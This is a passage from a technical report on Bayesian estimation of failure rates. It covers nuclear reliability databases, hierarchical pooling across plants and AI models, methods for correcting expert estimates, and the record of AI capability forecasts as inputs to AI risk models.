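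Failure rates can also rise. Using data through 2022, Idaho National Laboratory found that a type of emergency cooling system at eight US reactors had become significantly less reliable over the latest ten years. The laboratory found no significant trend in a similar study of emergency power systems at 93 reactors, which used data through 2024. Analysts therefore have to check each system for trends separately. *Guidelines for Analysis of Data Related to Ageing* (Rodionov, Kelly and Klügel, 2009) offers methods for finding and modeling trends as components age.

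A database may also group machines that do different jobs. Kiper and colleagues noticed that the group of motor-driven standby pumps had run for about 40 hours per start, which is far too long for pumps that normally sit idle. The group combined pumps that run only in tests and emergencies with others that also run in normal operation. Most of the running hours probably come from the busier pumps, so a plant that uses the published rate for an idle pump is relying mostly on data from pumps that are used differently. The 2020 update still has a single group of 1,311 pumps, now with about 47 hours per start.

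Changing a definition can alter a failure rate even when the equipment stays the same. For the steam-driven pumps that supply backup water to steam generators, the failure rate after the first hour was 1.4 per thousand hours. Kiper and colleagues suggest combining the data from the first hour and later hours, partly because there are few data on long runs. This would raise the rate for long runs by 77%, to 2.5 per thousand hours. They also found 132 cases of air-operated valves moving without a command in the NRC's data set, but only 67 in a related database. Two sets of entries for chillers were suspiciously identical.

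The published distributions can differ greatly in strength even when the data behind them look alike. Air-operated valves failed to open 50 times and failed to close 27 times in the same 165,942 demands. The table shows what each prior would imply for a plant with two failures in 1,000 demands.

| Failure mode | Industry prior | Prior mean | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve fails to open | beta(50.5, 166,000) | 0.030% | 0.031% |
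| Valve fails to close | beta(0.638, 3,380) | 0.019% | 0.060% |

For failures to close, Ma and colleagues estimated how much the true probability varies between plants. For failures to open, they pooled all the demands and added half a failure, as with a Jeffreys prior. They pool when the method for estimating variation gives no result or an extremely wide distribution. The pooled distribution describes uncertainty about the industry average and leaves out differences between plants. That is reasonable for a model of an average plant, but it can be far too confident as a prior for a particular plant. It is especially misleading if the analysts pooled because the plants seemed to differ too much.

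The original report often used much vaguer distributions, partly so that plants could use them as priors. The analysts dropped these distributions because they made the estimated frequency of core damage too uncertain. Anyone who borrows a published prior should therefore check how it was made, as well as its mean.

The databases are weakest on the rarest and most serious failures. The update lists no failure counts for valve ruptures. For several types of valve, the mean rate of internal ruptures is 2% of the rate of small internal leaks, which suggests that the rupture rates were calculated using a fixed ratio. The 90% ranges for these rupture rates span a factor of more than 40,000.

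### When a generic prior is usable

An analyst can borrow a prior from a failure database if four conditions hold:

1. **A defined population.** The analyst knows which machines the record covers and has good reason to think that the new one is similar.
2. **A defined event.** Different people reading the same report would agree on whether a failure occurred and which kind it was.
3. **Known exposure.** Someone has counted the demands or hours for the same machines.
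4. **Near-complete reporting.** If operators count every demand but report only 60% of failures, the rate comes out 40% too low, and collecting more years of data won't correct it.

AI systems come closest to meeting these conditions in laboratory evaluations. A developer that runs a model 500 times on a fixed task and scores every run by the same rule has a defined event, a known exposure and a complete record. The population is harder to define, because new models with different abilities replace old ones within months, whereas a diesel generator stays in service for decades. Real-world incidents mostly fail all four conditions. They involve many different systems and uses, incident databases and reporting laws define them differently, the public seldom knows how much the systems are used, and an unknown share of incidents is never discovered or reported. The nuclear databases also offer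 little precedent for deliberate misuse. ENSI's guideline excludes war, terrorism and sabotage, in line with international practice, while SaferAI's cyber models cover only deliberate attacks.

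## Pooling sparse data across plants or AI models

Plants differ, so one plant's record is only partly informative about another. This is why the US industry prior for diesel generators carries less weight than the record it is based on. Analysts use a two-level model to decide how much other plants' records should affect the estimate for a given plant. AI risk modelers could do the same if they can identify what corresponds to a plant.

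### A model with two levels

The upper level is the population-variability distribution, which describes how the true failure rate varies across a family of plants. It might be a gamma distribution, in which case q in the formulas below stands for its parameters α and β. Each plant's rate λᵢ is drawn from this distribution. At the lower level, each plant's number of failures xᵢ is drawn from a Poisson distribution that depends on λᵢ and the plant's exposure. Because q is unknown, the analyst gives it a prior, called a hyperprior.

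Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, reviewed this model for the German database ZEDB. With the plants numbered from 0 to n, the joint distribution is

p(q, λ₀, …, λₙ, x₀, …, xₙ) = p(q) × ∏ p(λᵢ | q) × p(xᵢ | λᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying over all plants. This formula relies on two assumptions of conditional independence:

1. Given q, a plant's rate is independent of the rates and counts at all other plants.
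2. Given a plant's rate, its count is independent of q and of the rates and counts at all other plants.

The first assumption fails if, for example, two plants share a badly designed pump that the others lack. The second fails if a breakdown at one plant prompts the others to inspect their equipment. If both hold, the posterior for the rate at plant 0 is

p(λ₀ | x₀, …, xₙ) ∝ p(x₀ | λ₀) × ∫ p(λ₀ | q) × p(q | x₁, …, xₙ) dq

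The other plants affect the estimate only through q. If the analyst already knew q, their records would add nothing.

### Kaplan's two-stage procedure

Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, proposed using Bayes' theorem twice, first to develop a generic prior and then to adapt it to a specific machine. The integrals were hard to compute at the time. According to Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, Kaplan got around this by allowing only a limited set of values, which turns the integrals into sums. A made-up example shows the steps:

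1. A component fails at a rate of either 0.1 or 1 per year. Under population curve A, 10% of plants have the high rate, and under curve B, 50% do. The hyperprior gives each curve a probability of 50%.
2. Ten other plants each run for a year. Nine have no failures and one has a single failure. This record is seven times as probable under A as under B, so the probability of A rises to 88%.
3. Averaging the two curves with their new weights gives the generic prior, which has a 15% chance that plant 0 has the high rate.
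4. Plant 0 then has two failures in a year, which is about 41 times as probable at the high rate. The chance of the high rate rises from 15% to 88%, and the estimated rate from 0.23 to 0.89 failures per year.

Several US utilities used Kaplan's procedure in their risk assessments. *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment*, a review, describes it as an older approach from a time when software and computers were more limited. Two-stage models were still standard practice when the journal version of *Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2005) reported that ZEDB and the Swedish T-Book used them.

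### Empirical Bayes and full hierarchical Bayes

In empirical Bayes, the analyst finds the values of α and β that make all the plants' records most probable, then treats those values as known. This requires no hyperprior. Full hierarchical Bayes instead averages over all plausible pairs of values, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo. Analysts working for the NRC have mostly used empirical Bayes, including in the 2007 report on industry averages.

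Kelly and Atwood compare the two methods on 23 sources of data about losses of offsite power, which together recorded 29 events in about 332 years. Empirical Bayes gives α = 2.1 and β = 23 years, so the average rate is 0.09 per year. The table uses these values to update five of the records.

| Events | Years | Observed rate | Weight on the group mean | Updated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.25 | 85% | 0.12 |
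| 3 | 10.9 | 0.28 | 68% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 0.23 | 52% | 0.16 |
| 0 | 10.1 | 0 | 70% | 0.06 |
| 0 | 26.3 | 0 | 47% | 0.04 |

Every estimate moves toward the group mean, an effect called shrinkage. Estimates from short records move the most because short records are the most likely to be extreme by chance. Shrinkage can change how the sources rank. The source with three events in 10.9 years has the highest observed rate, but the one with five events in 21.5 years has the highest updated rate.

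Full hierarchical Bayes gives almost the same population curve, with a mean of 0.09 and a 90% interval of 0.02 to 0.20. Its intervals are usually wider than those of empirical Bayes because they include the uncertainty about α and β. It is also easier to get wrong. In Kelly and Atwood's first attempt, two sampling chains still gave different results after more than a million steps, because α and β were so strongly correlated that the sampler could hardly move. When they described the same gamma curve by its mean and relative spread, the chains gave matching results within a few thousand steps.

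One objection to empirical Bayes is that it uses a plant's data twice, once to estimate the prior and again to update it. A companion paper by Bunea, Cooke and colleagues (2003), *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution*, illustrates this with an example. Five plants each have five failures in 10,000 hours, and a sixth has none. J. K. Vaurio's 1987 version of empirical Bayes estimates the sixth plant's rate at 0.58 failures per 10,000 hours, while the companion paper's two-stage model gives 1.3. Because the other five records are identical, the only evidence that plants differ is the sixth plant's zero, which empirical Bayes uses first to widen the prior and then to lower the estimate. The two-stage figure is not a reliable benchmark either, because it depends on how the analyst divides the range of possible rates into cells.

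The full hierarchical model offers a reply to the objection. Its posterior can also take the form

p(λ₀ | x₀, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(λ₀ | x₀, q) × p(q | x₀, …, xₙ) dq

Here, too, x₀ appears twice, but the formula follows from a joint distribution that contains each count only once. The real flaw of empirical Bayes is that it uses a single value of q in place of all the plausible ones. This does little harm when long records from many plants determine q precisely, but with only six plants it can greatly understate the uncertainty in the estimates.

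### When most counts are zero

The NRC handbook contrasts two data sets. One has 361 reactor scrams (rapid emergency shutdowns) in a single year, or several per plant, which is enough to distinguish real differences between plants from chance variation. The other has only six pump failures across 68 plants, so at least 62 plants had none.

A simplified version of the pump data, in which every plant has the same exposure, shows why such a set is difficult. If the six failures happened at six different plants, the counts vary slightly less than they would by chance if all plants had the same rate. Empirical Bayes then estimates no variation between plants and gives each one the average rate, as if that were certain. If one plant had two of the six failures, matching the mean and variance gives a gamma curve with α = 0.33, which means that plants differ widely, and the estimate for that plant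 becomes 5.5 times the average. Moving a single failure can therefore reverse the conclusion, although there is a 20% chance that some plant has two or more failures even if all the rates are equal. Such problems probably explain why Ma and colleagues sometimes gave up on estimating variation and pooled all the demands.

Vaurio's method does not work if every count is zero. It calculates the mean m and variance V of the plants' rates, then sets α = m²/V and β = m/V. When all counts are zero, m and V are also zero, so both formulas divide zero by zero. Full hierarchical Bayes still gives an answer, but the hyperprior largely determines how low the estimate is and how much plants appear to differ.

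### Why the hyperprior matters

Collecting more years of data from the same plants does not necessarily solve the problem. Each plant's observed rate approaches its true rate, but even knowing ten rates exactly gives only ten observations of the population curve. Bunea and colleagues conclude that with about ten plants, the data will never outweigh the hyperprior.

Suppose we know the true rates at ten plants exactly, the population curve is lognormal, and the ten rates have a spread corresponding to an error factor of 10. A 95% confidence interval for the population's error factor would still run from about 5 to 67. This uncertainty strongly affects the estimate for a new plant but hardly affects the estimate for a plant with a long record.

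The gamma model's α and β are also hard to estimate separately. If both increase in a fixed ratio, the curve keeps its mean but narrows until all plants have practically the same rate. The likelihood therefore has a long ridge along which different pairs of values fit the data almost equally well. Bunea and colleagues state that the likelihood has no peak at all, but this is not true in general. Kelly and Atwood found a peak for the offsite power data. The data set that Bunea and colleagues plotted, which has 18 failures at 12 plants with 24,000 hours each, also has a peak, at about α = 0.96 and β = 15,000 hours. Their plot does not show it because they cut off β at 5,000 hours.

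Their practical warning is still right, because the likelihood along the ridge in that data set never drops below about one eighteenth of its peak, however large α and β become. With a flat hyperprior, the total area under the likelihood is therefore infinite. The analyst has to cut off the range somewhere, and the result depends on where. An earlier review of the Swedish method found that plausible cutoffs could change the median and the 95th percentile by up to a factor of five. Unlike the Jeffreys prior for a single rate, a hyperprior with infinite area may never become a proper distribution.

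A lognormal population curve avoids some of these difficulties. For the 12 plants, its likelihood has a clear peak, so any range that includes the peak gives nearly the same result. With only three plants and one failure among them, Bunea and colleagues found no visible peak for the lognormal either. The choice of hyperprior also still mattered. In a group of six plants with four failures in total, four versions of Jeffreys' rule, all meant to represent ignorance, gave median rates for one plant from 0.20 to 0.77 failures per 10,000 hours.

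When failure rates differ by orders of magnitude between plants, the choice between a gamma and a lognormal distribution can matter even more than the choice of hyperprior. Kelly and Atwood reanalyzed failure rates of digital control equipment, which varied enormously between sources.

| Population curve | Hyperprior for the spread | Median | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | Vague | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.00000007 to 0.43 |
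| Lognormal | Narrow range taken from the data | 0.007 | 0.29 | 0.00009 to 0.49 |
| Lognormal | Vague | 0.007 | 1.1 | 0.00006 to 0.55 |

The medians and upper limits are similar, but the highest mean is 12 times the lowest. The mean of a lognormal distribution is exp(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, so a few very large values of σ can make it much larger. In the last row, the mean is above the 95th percentile. Kelly and Atwood recommend the median as more representative in such cases. They also warn against using the data to set the hyperprior's range, because doing so had cut off the larger values of σ. The median is less useful for a model that multiplies rates to get expected damage, because expected damage depends on means. An analyst using such a model should report how much the result changes with the choice of population curve.

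### What corresponds to a plant?

In an AI risk model, several things could take the place of a plant.

| Unit | Record for each unit | Problem with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Repeated runs of one AI model | Test tasks may not represent real attacks |
| Model version | Runs on a fixed set of tasks | Versions share training methods and become more capable |
| Developer | Incidents involving its models | There are few leading developers, so the hyperprior stays influential |
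| Deployment | Incidents per amount of use | Amounts of use are seldom public; users and safeguards differ |

Pooling assumes that the units are exchangeable: before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate from one unit than from another, so swapping their labels would make no difference. Power plants meet this condition only roughly because they differ in age and design. Successive AI models clearly violate it, since developers build each generation to be more capable than the last.

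Suppose four successive versions of a model complete an attack step in 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% of 20 runs each. If the versions were exchangeable, every order of these rates would be equally likely, and the chance of the rates rising with each version would be 1 in 24. An analyst who pools the versions anyway gets a beta prior with a mean of 25% and the weight of about five runs. If a fifth version then succeeds in three of four runs, its updated estimate is 47%, barely above the 45% that the same prior gives for the fourth version. The older versions pull down the estimate for the newest version, which usually matters most for risk.

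The remedy is to pool deviations from a trend. A straight line through the four versions' log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), predicts about 74% for the fifth. If the prior had this mean and the same weight as before, the estimate after the four runs would still be about 74%. But four points are a weak basis for a trend, and a change in training method could break it. Modelers could use general capability scores instead of version numbers, which would also let them compare models from different developers.

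Shared training is a separate problem, because it violates the first independence assumption. If the success rates of ten models have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, data from all ten estimate the average of the wider population no more precisely than data from 1.8 independent models would. The analyst can account for this by adding a level for model families between the individual model and the whole population. The estimate for a new model would then draw mostly on data from its close relatives and less on data from other families. However, the analyst needs data on several families to estimate how much they differ.

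### Pooling in AI evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has developed software for this kind of analysis. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, use hierarchical models that can have levels for AI models, subject areas, benchmarks and individual tasks. A simplified version of their model for subject areas is

logit(pⱼ) = θⱼ, with θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

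where pⱼ is the success rate in area j, logit(p) is the log-odds, and μ and σ have hyperpriors. The normal distribution of θ plays the same role as the population-variability distribution.

In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Converting the standard errors that evaluators usually report into 95% intervals gives almost the same ranges, 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Pooling changed little because each area had more than a thousand questions. Luettgau and colleagues point out that the hierarchical intervals are much wider than the usual standard errors, but this compares 95% intervals with unconverted standard errors.

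The hierarchical model did change the overall score, putting it halfway between the coding and reasoning scores. The simple average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them were about reasoning. The halfway score is a better summary if the two skills are equally important, but averaging the coding and reasoning scores would give much the same figure. A risk modeler would weight the skills by how often an attacker needs each one.

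The hyperpriors in this example would influence a small data set much more. Luettgau and colleagues call them mildly informative, but the one for σ has a scale of only 0.1. It puts 95% of its probability below about 0.2, which corresponds to differences of about five percentage points around a success rate of 50%. The two areas differed by 37 points, and the data overrode the hyperprior only because there were so many questions. If σ were 0.2 and each area had only ten questions, an area's estimate would move about 9% of the way from the group mean to the area's own score. Before using such a model on sparse data, an evaluator should check how large a difference its hyperpriors allow.

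The proposed method for judging whether two AI models perform equally well has a similar weakness. It classes them as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely within the other's. With only a few runs, an interval can be so wide that it contains almost any other, and a lack of data would then count as evidence that the models are equal. It is safer to decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible, then calculate the posterior probability that the true difference is that small.

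Pooling across tasks is more clearly useful. Luettgau and colleagues tested four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten runs per task and setting. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. They therefore used a statistical model in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a shared beta distribution, much as each plant has its own failure rate.

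How much the data should count in an update depends on whether repeated runs on the same task are independent. Ten runs on each of 165 tasks make 1,650 attempts. If all the attempts were independent and the average success rate were 50%, the standard error would be 1.2 percentage points. If the result on each task is always the same, the nine extra runs per task add no information, and the standard error of the average success rate for tasks of the same kind is 3.9 points. In that case, an analyst who updated a beta prior with all 1,650 attempts would give the evaluation ten times too much weight.

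Differences between tasks also affect what repeated attempts can achieve. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates these differences from random variation between runs of the same task, and applies this to measures such as pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If an AI system has a 50% chance on every task, five attempts succeed at least once 97% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, pass@5 is still 50%. Both systems have the same average score, but the first would be far more useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

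Some evidence suggests that hierarchical models work better with small samples. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, compares four methods of estimating uncertainty. On a benchmark for AI agents, a hierarchical Bayesian model's estimate of the effect of extra reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than an estimate from the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of related results. This stability doesn't establish accuracy, since a strong hyperprior also keeps estimates from moving. Comparing small-sample estimates with the results of much larger evaluations would show whether the models are also more accurate.

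Such models are still largely absent from AI evaluation, according to the same paper. Some developers of statistical tools prefer other methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a mostly non-Bayesian toolkit for small evaluations, although it acknowledges that one of its recommended intervals is evidence for Bayesian methods.

A risk modeler pooling results from a handful of AI models will have to rely on judgment for the hyperprior. Experts could supply it by estimating both the average success rate and how much the rate varies between comparable models. If they say, for instance, that nine out of ten comparable models would succeed on an attack step between 20% and 60% of the time, the modeler can fit a population curve to that range. The experts' uncertainty about the two ends of the range then becomes the hyperprior.

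## Correcting expert estimates for past errors

Experts who supply a prior or hyperprior can be wrong, and new data may be too sparse to reveal the error. If the same experts have made similar estimates before and the true values are now known, the analyst can use that record to correct the new estimates.

### The estimate as data

In the examples so far, the expert's range has served as the prior. Morris proposed a different approach in two papers from the 1970s, which *Data-Informed Calibration and Aggregation of Expert Judgment in a Bayesian Framework* (Shirazi, 2009) credits as the first formal Bayesian treatment of expert judgment. The analyst starts with a separate prior, often a vague one, and treats the expert's estimate as data about the true value. The likelihood is the probability that the expert would give this estimate if the true value were a particular number. Like readings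 from a bathroom scale, the expert's estimates may be consistently too high or too low and may also vary randomly.

Mosleh and Apostolakis (1986), in *The Assessment of Probability Distributions from Expert Opinions*, developed a likelihood that allows for random error, systematic bias and dependence between experts. Risk analysts often work with ratios, so the usual version is multiplicative:

ln u′ = ln u + ln b + ε

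where u is the true value, u′ is the estimate, b is the expert's bias, and ε is random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. An expert with b = 2 typically gives twice the true value. If the analyst's own prior is vague, the posterior for u is lognormal with a median of u′/b and an error factor of e^(1.645σ). The bias shifts the distribution and the noise determines its width. The NRC's training course describes the two extremes. With no bias and no noise, the analyst simply adopts the expert's value, and with infinite noise the estimate has no effect. For probabilities close to 1, log-odds are safer than logarithms because a corrected value then can't exceed 100%.

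The analyst's prior can also come from real events. In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) used operating experience, including near misses, to estimate how often reactor cores melt. They then updated that estimate with the Reactor Safety Study's, treating the study as a single expert.

Errors that experts share are the most damaging. Nine experts with strongly correlated errors may be less informative than two independent ones, and AI models that share training have the same problem. Biases also compound across nodes. In a model that multiplies ten probabilities, like SaferAI's ransomware model, setting each one 10% too high makes the result 2.6 times its correct value.

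### An example with five past estimates

Suppose an expert estimated the yearly number of attacks by each of five criminal groups, and investigators later established the true numbers. The figures are made up.

| Estimate | True number | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 240 | 300 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| 60 | 150 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| 500 | 400 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 120 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

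The logarithms have a mean m of −0.60 and a standard deviation s of 0.62. The best estimate of the bias is e^(−0.60), or 0.55, so this expert's estimates are typically a little over half the true number.

Suppose the expert gives the baseline range from the ransomware model, 75 to 500 attempts per group per year, with a median of 194. Dividing the median by 0.55 raises it to about 353. If the analyst knew the bias and noise exactly, the 90% range would be about 127 to 980. But five cases give only rough estimates of both. With vague priors for both, the logarithm of the true value follows a Student's t distribution, which resembles a bell curve with heavier tails. It has n − 1 degrees of freedom, a center of ln u′ − m and a scale of s × √(1 + 1/n), where n is the number of past cases. The 90% range is then about 83 to 1,500.

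The evidence for the shift is weak, because the 90% credible interval for the bias runs from 0.30 to 0.99 and barely excludes 1, the value for an unbiased expert. An analyst with a prior belief that experts are roughly unbiased, weighted as equal to five past cases, would halve the shift on the log scale and get a median of about 262. Converting the t distribution's values back from logarithms also gives an infinite mean, so a model of expected damage needs an upper limit or an informative prior for the noise.

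This calculation uses only the center of the expert's new range. If the past estimates also came with ranges, the analyst could divide each estimate's error by the width of its range to learn how much to widen the new range.

Updating on the earlier record of ten attempts in 30 days gives an estimate of about 140 attempts per year for that group with either the original or the corrected prior. The correction matters most for nodes with no data, but experts often have no track record on those nodes either.

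### How well corrections transfer

Shirazi tested such corrections on 1,922 estimates with known outcomes, from more than 60 fields. The estimates ranged from benzene concentrations to hotel occupancy, and some came from forecasting models with expert input. A correction based on errors from the same case brought an average of 77% of estimates closer to the truth across 28 cases, though many of these cases seem to have contributed only about seven estimates. In the case that drew on a large database of formal expert studies at Delft University of Technology, 63% of estimates improved.

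A generic correction based on errors from all fields improved only 50% to 52% of estimates, about as many as a shift in a random direction would. Part of the failure probably comes from how Shirazi built the correction. It divides each estimate by about 1.27, although the median ratio of estimate to truth was 1.0. Shirazi had fitted a three-parameter curve to the errors, but the correction omits the parameter that moves the whole curve down by 0.24. Even a better generic correction would have had little typical bias to remove.

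A generic record may be more useful for deciding how wide a range should be. *A Meta-Data Informed Comparison of Expert Judgment Reliability* (Mosleh and Feldman, 2016) compares 6,635 predictions with the true values, separating physical quantities, such as masses and times, from probabilities and frequencies.

| | Physical quantities | Probabilities and frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong by a factor of 2 or more | 31% | nearly 50% |
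| Wrong by a factor of 10 or more | 8% | about 20% |
| 80% range for the true value | 0.34 to 3.45 times the estimate | 0.08 to 7 times the estimate |
| 90% range for the true value | 0.17 to 9.8 times the estimate | 0.02 to 36 times the estimate |

Based on this record, an expert's estimate of 1% has an 80% range of 0.08% to 7%. The probability data cover only nine topics, although one is whether attacks on computer systems would succeed. Mosleh and Feldman also found that experts mostly overestimated very small probabilities. Random error partly explains this pattern when cases are sorted by their true values, because the lowest true values leave more room for errors upward. An analyst knows only the estimate, not the true value, so this finding does not justify lowering every small estimate.

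### Weighting experts instead of correcting them

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their track record on questions in their own field to which the analyst knows the answers (Cooke, 2013, *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*). For each question, experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If their probabilities are accurate, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest.

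The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With N questions, pᵢ for the expected shares and sᵢ for the observed ones, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose that, on ten questions, one expert's true values fall into the four intervals 0, 5, 4 and 1 times, and another's fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. Their scores are 0.68 and 0.0018. The analyst multiplies each score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and averages the experts' distributions with the resulting weights. Experts below a chosen calibration threshold get no weight. Information scores usually differ much less than calibration scores, so a badly calibrated expert can't gain much by giving narrow ranges.

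| | Error model | Classical model |
|---|---|---|
| What the record changes | The center and width of each estimate | The weight of each expert |
| Main assumption | New errors will resemble past ones | Experts who do well on the test questions also do well on the real ones |
| Bias shared by all experts | Can correct it | Cannot correct it |

The last row matters most for AI risk. If all nine experts in a panel underestimate a value, no set of weights can raise the average above their highest estimate.

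Validation studies support the idea that track records are informative. *Expert Elicitation* reviewed 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and early 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of these studies, but the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights. A fairer test sets the weights on some questions and scores the weighted estimates on others. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of invasive fish in Lake Erie, ran such a test and found that the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

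Differences in experts' performance could also be due to luck. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) tested this on 49 studies by randomly shuffling answers among the experts in each panel. Performance differed more in the real panels than chance could explain, so some experts are persistently better than others. Much of this evidence comes from the method's inventor and collaborators. In a review of the wider literature, Shirazi notes that simple averages often do nearly as well as more elaborate Bayesian combinations.

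### How nuclear estimates fared

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) took its failure data from unstructured surveys of experts, according to Bedford and Cooke (2012). Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the study for the NRC and judged that it greatly understated its uncertainty. A later comparison with operating experience, *WASH-1400* (1981), disagreed with the word "greatly" and concluded that the study's median for core melt was at most a factor of four too low. That comparison predates the three core melts at Fukushima in 2011.

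Engineers have also checked estimates of more common events. One study, described in a 1992 review for the NRC, compared expert estimates of repair times with plant records. In 11 of 12 cases, the estimated mean was within a factor of four of the recorded one, and it was too high in nine. But the experts underestimated how much repair times varied between plants and components. In a study of space systems, the true value fell outside the experts' 90% ranges in 35 of 80 cases, instead of the expected eight.

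Prompt feedback seems to help. The same review describes 17,514 rain forecasts by professionals in Chicago, whose probabilities matched the observed frequencies almost perfectly. These forecasters learn the outcome within about a day, while people who estimate rare accidents may never learn it.

Ranges that are too narrow also make a prior less responsive to new data. In an example from the NRC's course, an event occurred 10 times in 100 years. With gamma priors, an expert range of 0.2 to 0.4 events per year gives an updated estimate of about 0.18, while a range of 0.05 to 0.5 gives about 0.11, close to the observed 0.10.

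By 1980, Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues had proposed, in *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*, using generic distributions from the literature as priors for individual plants. If the ranges in the literature were too narrow, plant data would have too little influence. Several risk assessments therefore widened the WASH-1400 distributions, as Martz (1984) describes in *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses*. The popular method treated the published 5th and 95th percentiles as the 20th and 80th. Martz used empirical Bayes to estimate how much widening the data supported. In one case, Martz could justify at most treating them as the 12th and 88th. In another, the popular method gave a distribution more than a hundred times as broad as the empirical Bayes one.

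The table shows the effect of widening the earlier loss-of-coolant prior, which had a median of 0.001 per reactor-year and an error factor of 10. The last column again assumes 2,102 reactor-years without an accident.

| Probability in each tail beyond the original range | Error factor | Prior mean | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.0027 | 0.00035 |
| 12% | 25 | 0.0068 | 0.00025 |
| 20% | 90 | 0.042 | 0.00017 |

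Widening the range to 20% tails multiplies the prior mean by 16 but halves the updated estimate. The accident-free record rules out most of the new upper tail and barely changes the new lower tail. An analyst who widens a prior to be cautious may therefore end up with a lower estimate of risk.

Correcting individual numbers also doesn't fix errors in the model's structure. In a European exercise described in the 1992 review, eight teams estimated the failure probability of the same reactor system, and the highest estimate was 25 times the lowest. When the teams used the same fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, the ratio fell to 9. When they also used the same data, it fell to nearly 1, although agreement alone doesn't show that the estimates were right.

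### The record of AI forecasts

Experts on AI risk have a short track record, and most of it concerns AI capabilities. The most relevant study for biological risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (generalists who did well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments). Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Participants estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that risk would change under 13 AI capability scenarios and with various safeguards.

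They also predicted when AI would reach these capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched that team by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

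This error is large but is weak evidence of a general bias. All 68 participants answered the same question about the same technology, so their errors amount to roughly one observation of a shared bias. One observation cannot be used to estimate how much the bias in the error model varies from question to question. Also, most forecasts for the capabilities fell between 2030 and 2040, so the only errors that could have been found in 2025 were forecasts that were too late.

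Questions with fixed dates avoid the second problem. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, using the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress, according to the institute's summary of the results. Language models scored much higher than expected on three benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. On average, the experts had given the observed AI outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

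Other forecasts show a less consistent bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with end-of-year results. The median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved), but too low on OSWorld, which tests computer use (60% predicted, 72.6% achieved), and on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark (62% predicted, 82% achieved). An analysis from July 2021, cited in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, with forecasters expecting faster progress than occurred. An analyst could reasonably move forecasts of AI capabilities somewhat earlier, but shouldn't assume that the size or direction of the bias is constant.

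### From timing errors to estimates of harm

When a capability arrives early, an estimate of total risk should often rise even without a correction for bias. Suppose an expert gives AI a 20% chance of having a certain capability by 2028, and puts the annual risk of a disaster at 1% with the capability and 0.2% without it. The expert's total is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.2%, or 0.36%. If the capability arrives in 2025, the total becomes 1%, which follows from the expert's own numbers even though the expert was wrong about the timing.

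Whether the 1% is itself too low is a separate question. Correcting it would require similar harm estimates with known outcomes, and almost none exist. Waiting won't solve this soon, because ten years without a disaster would be likely whether the annual risk were 1% (a 90% probability) or 0.2% (98%).

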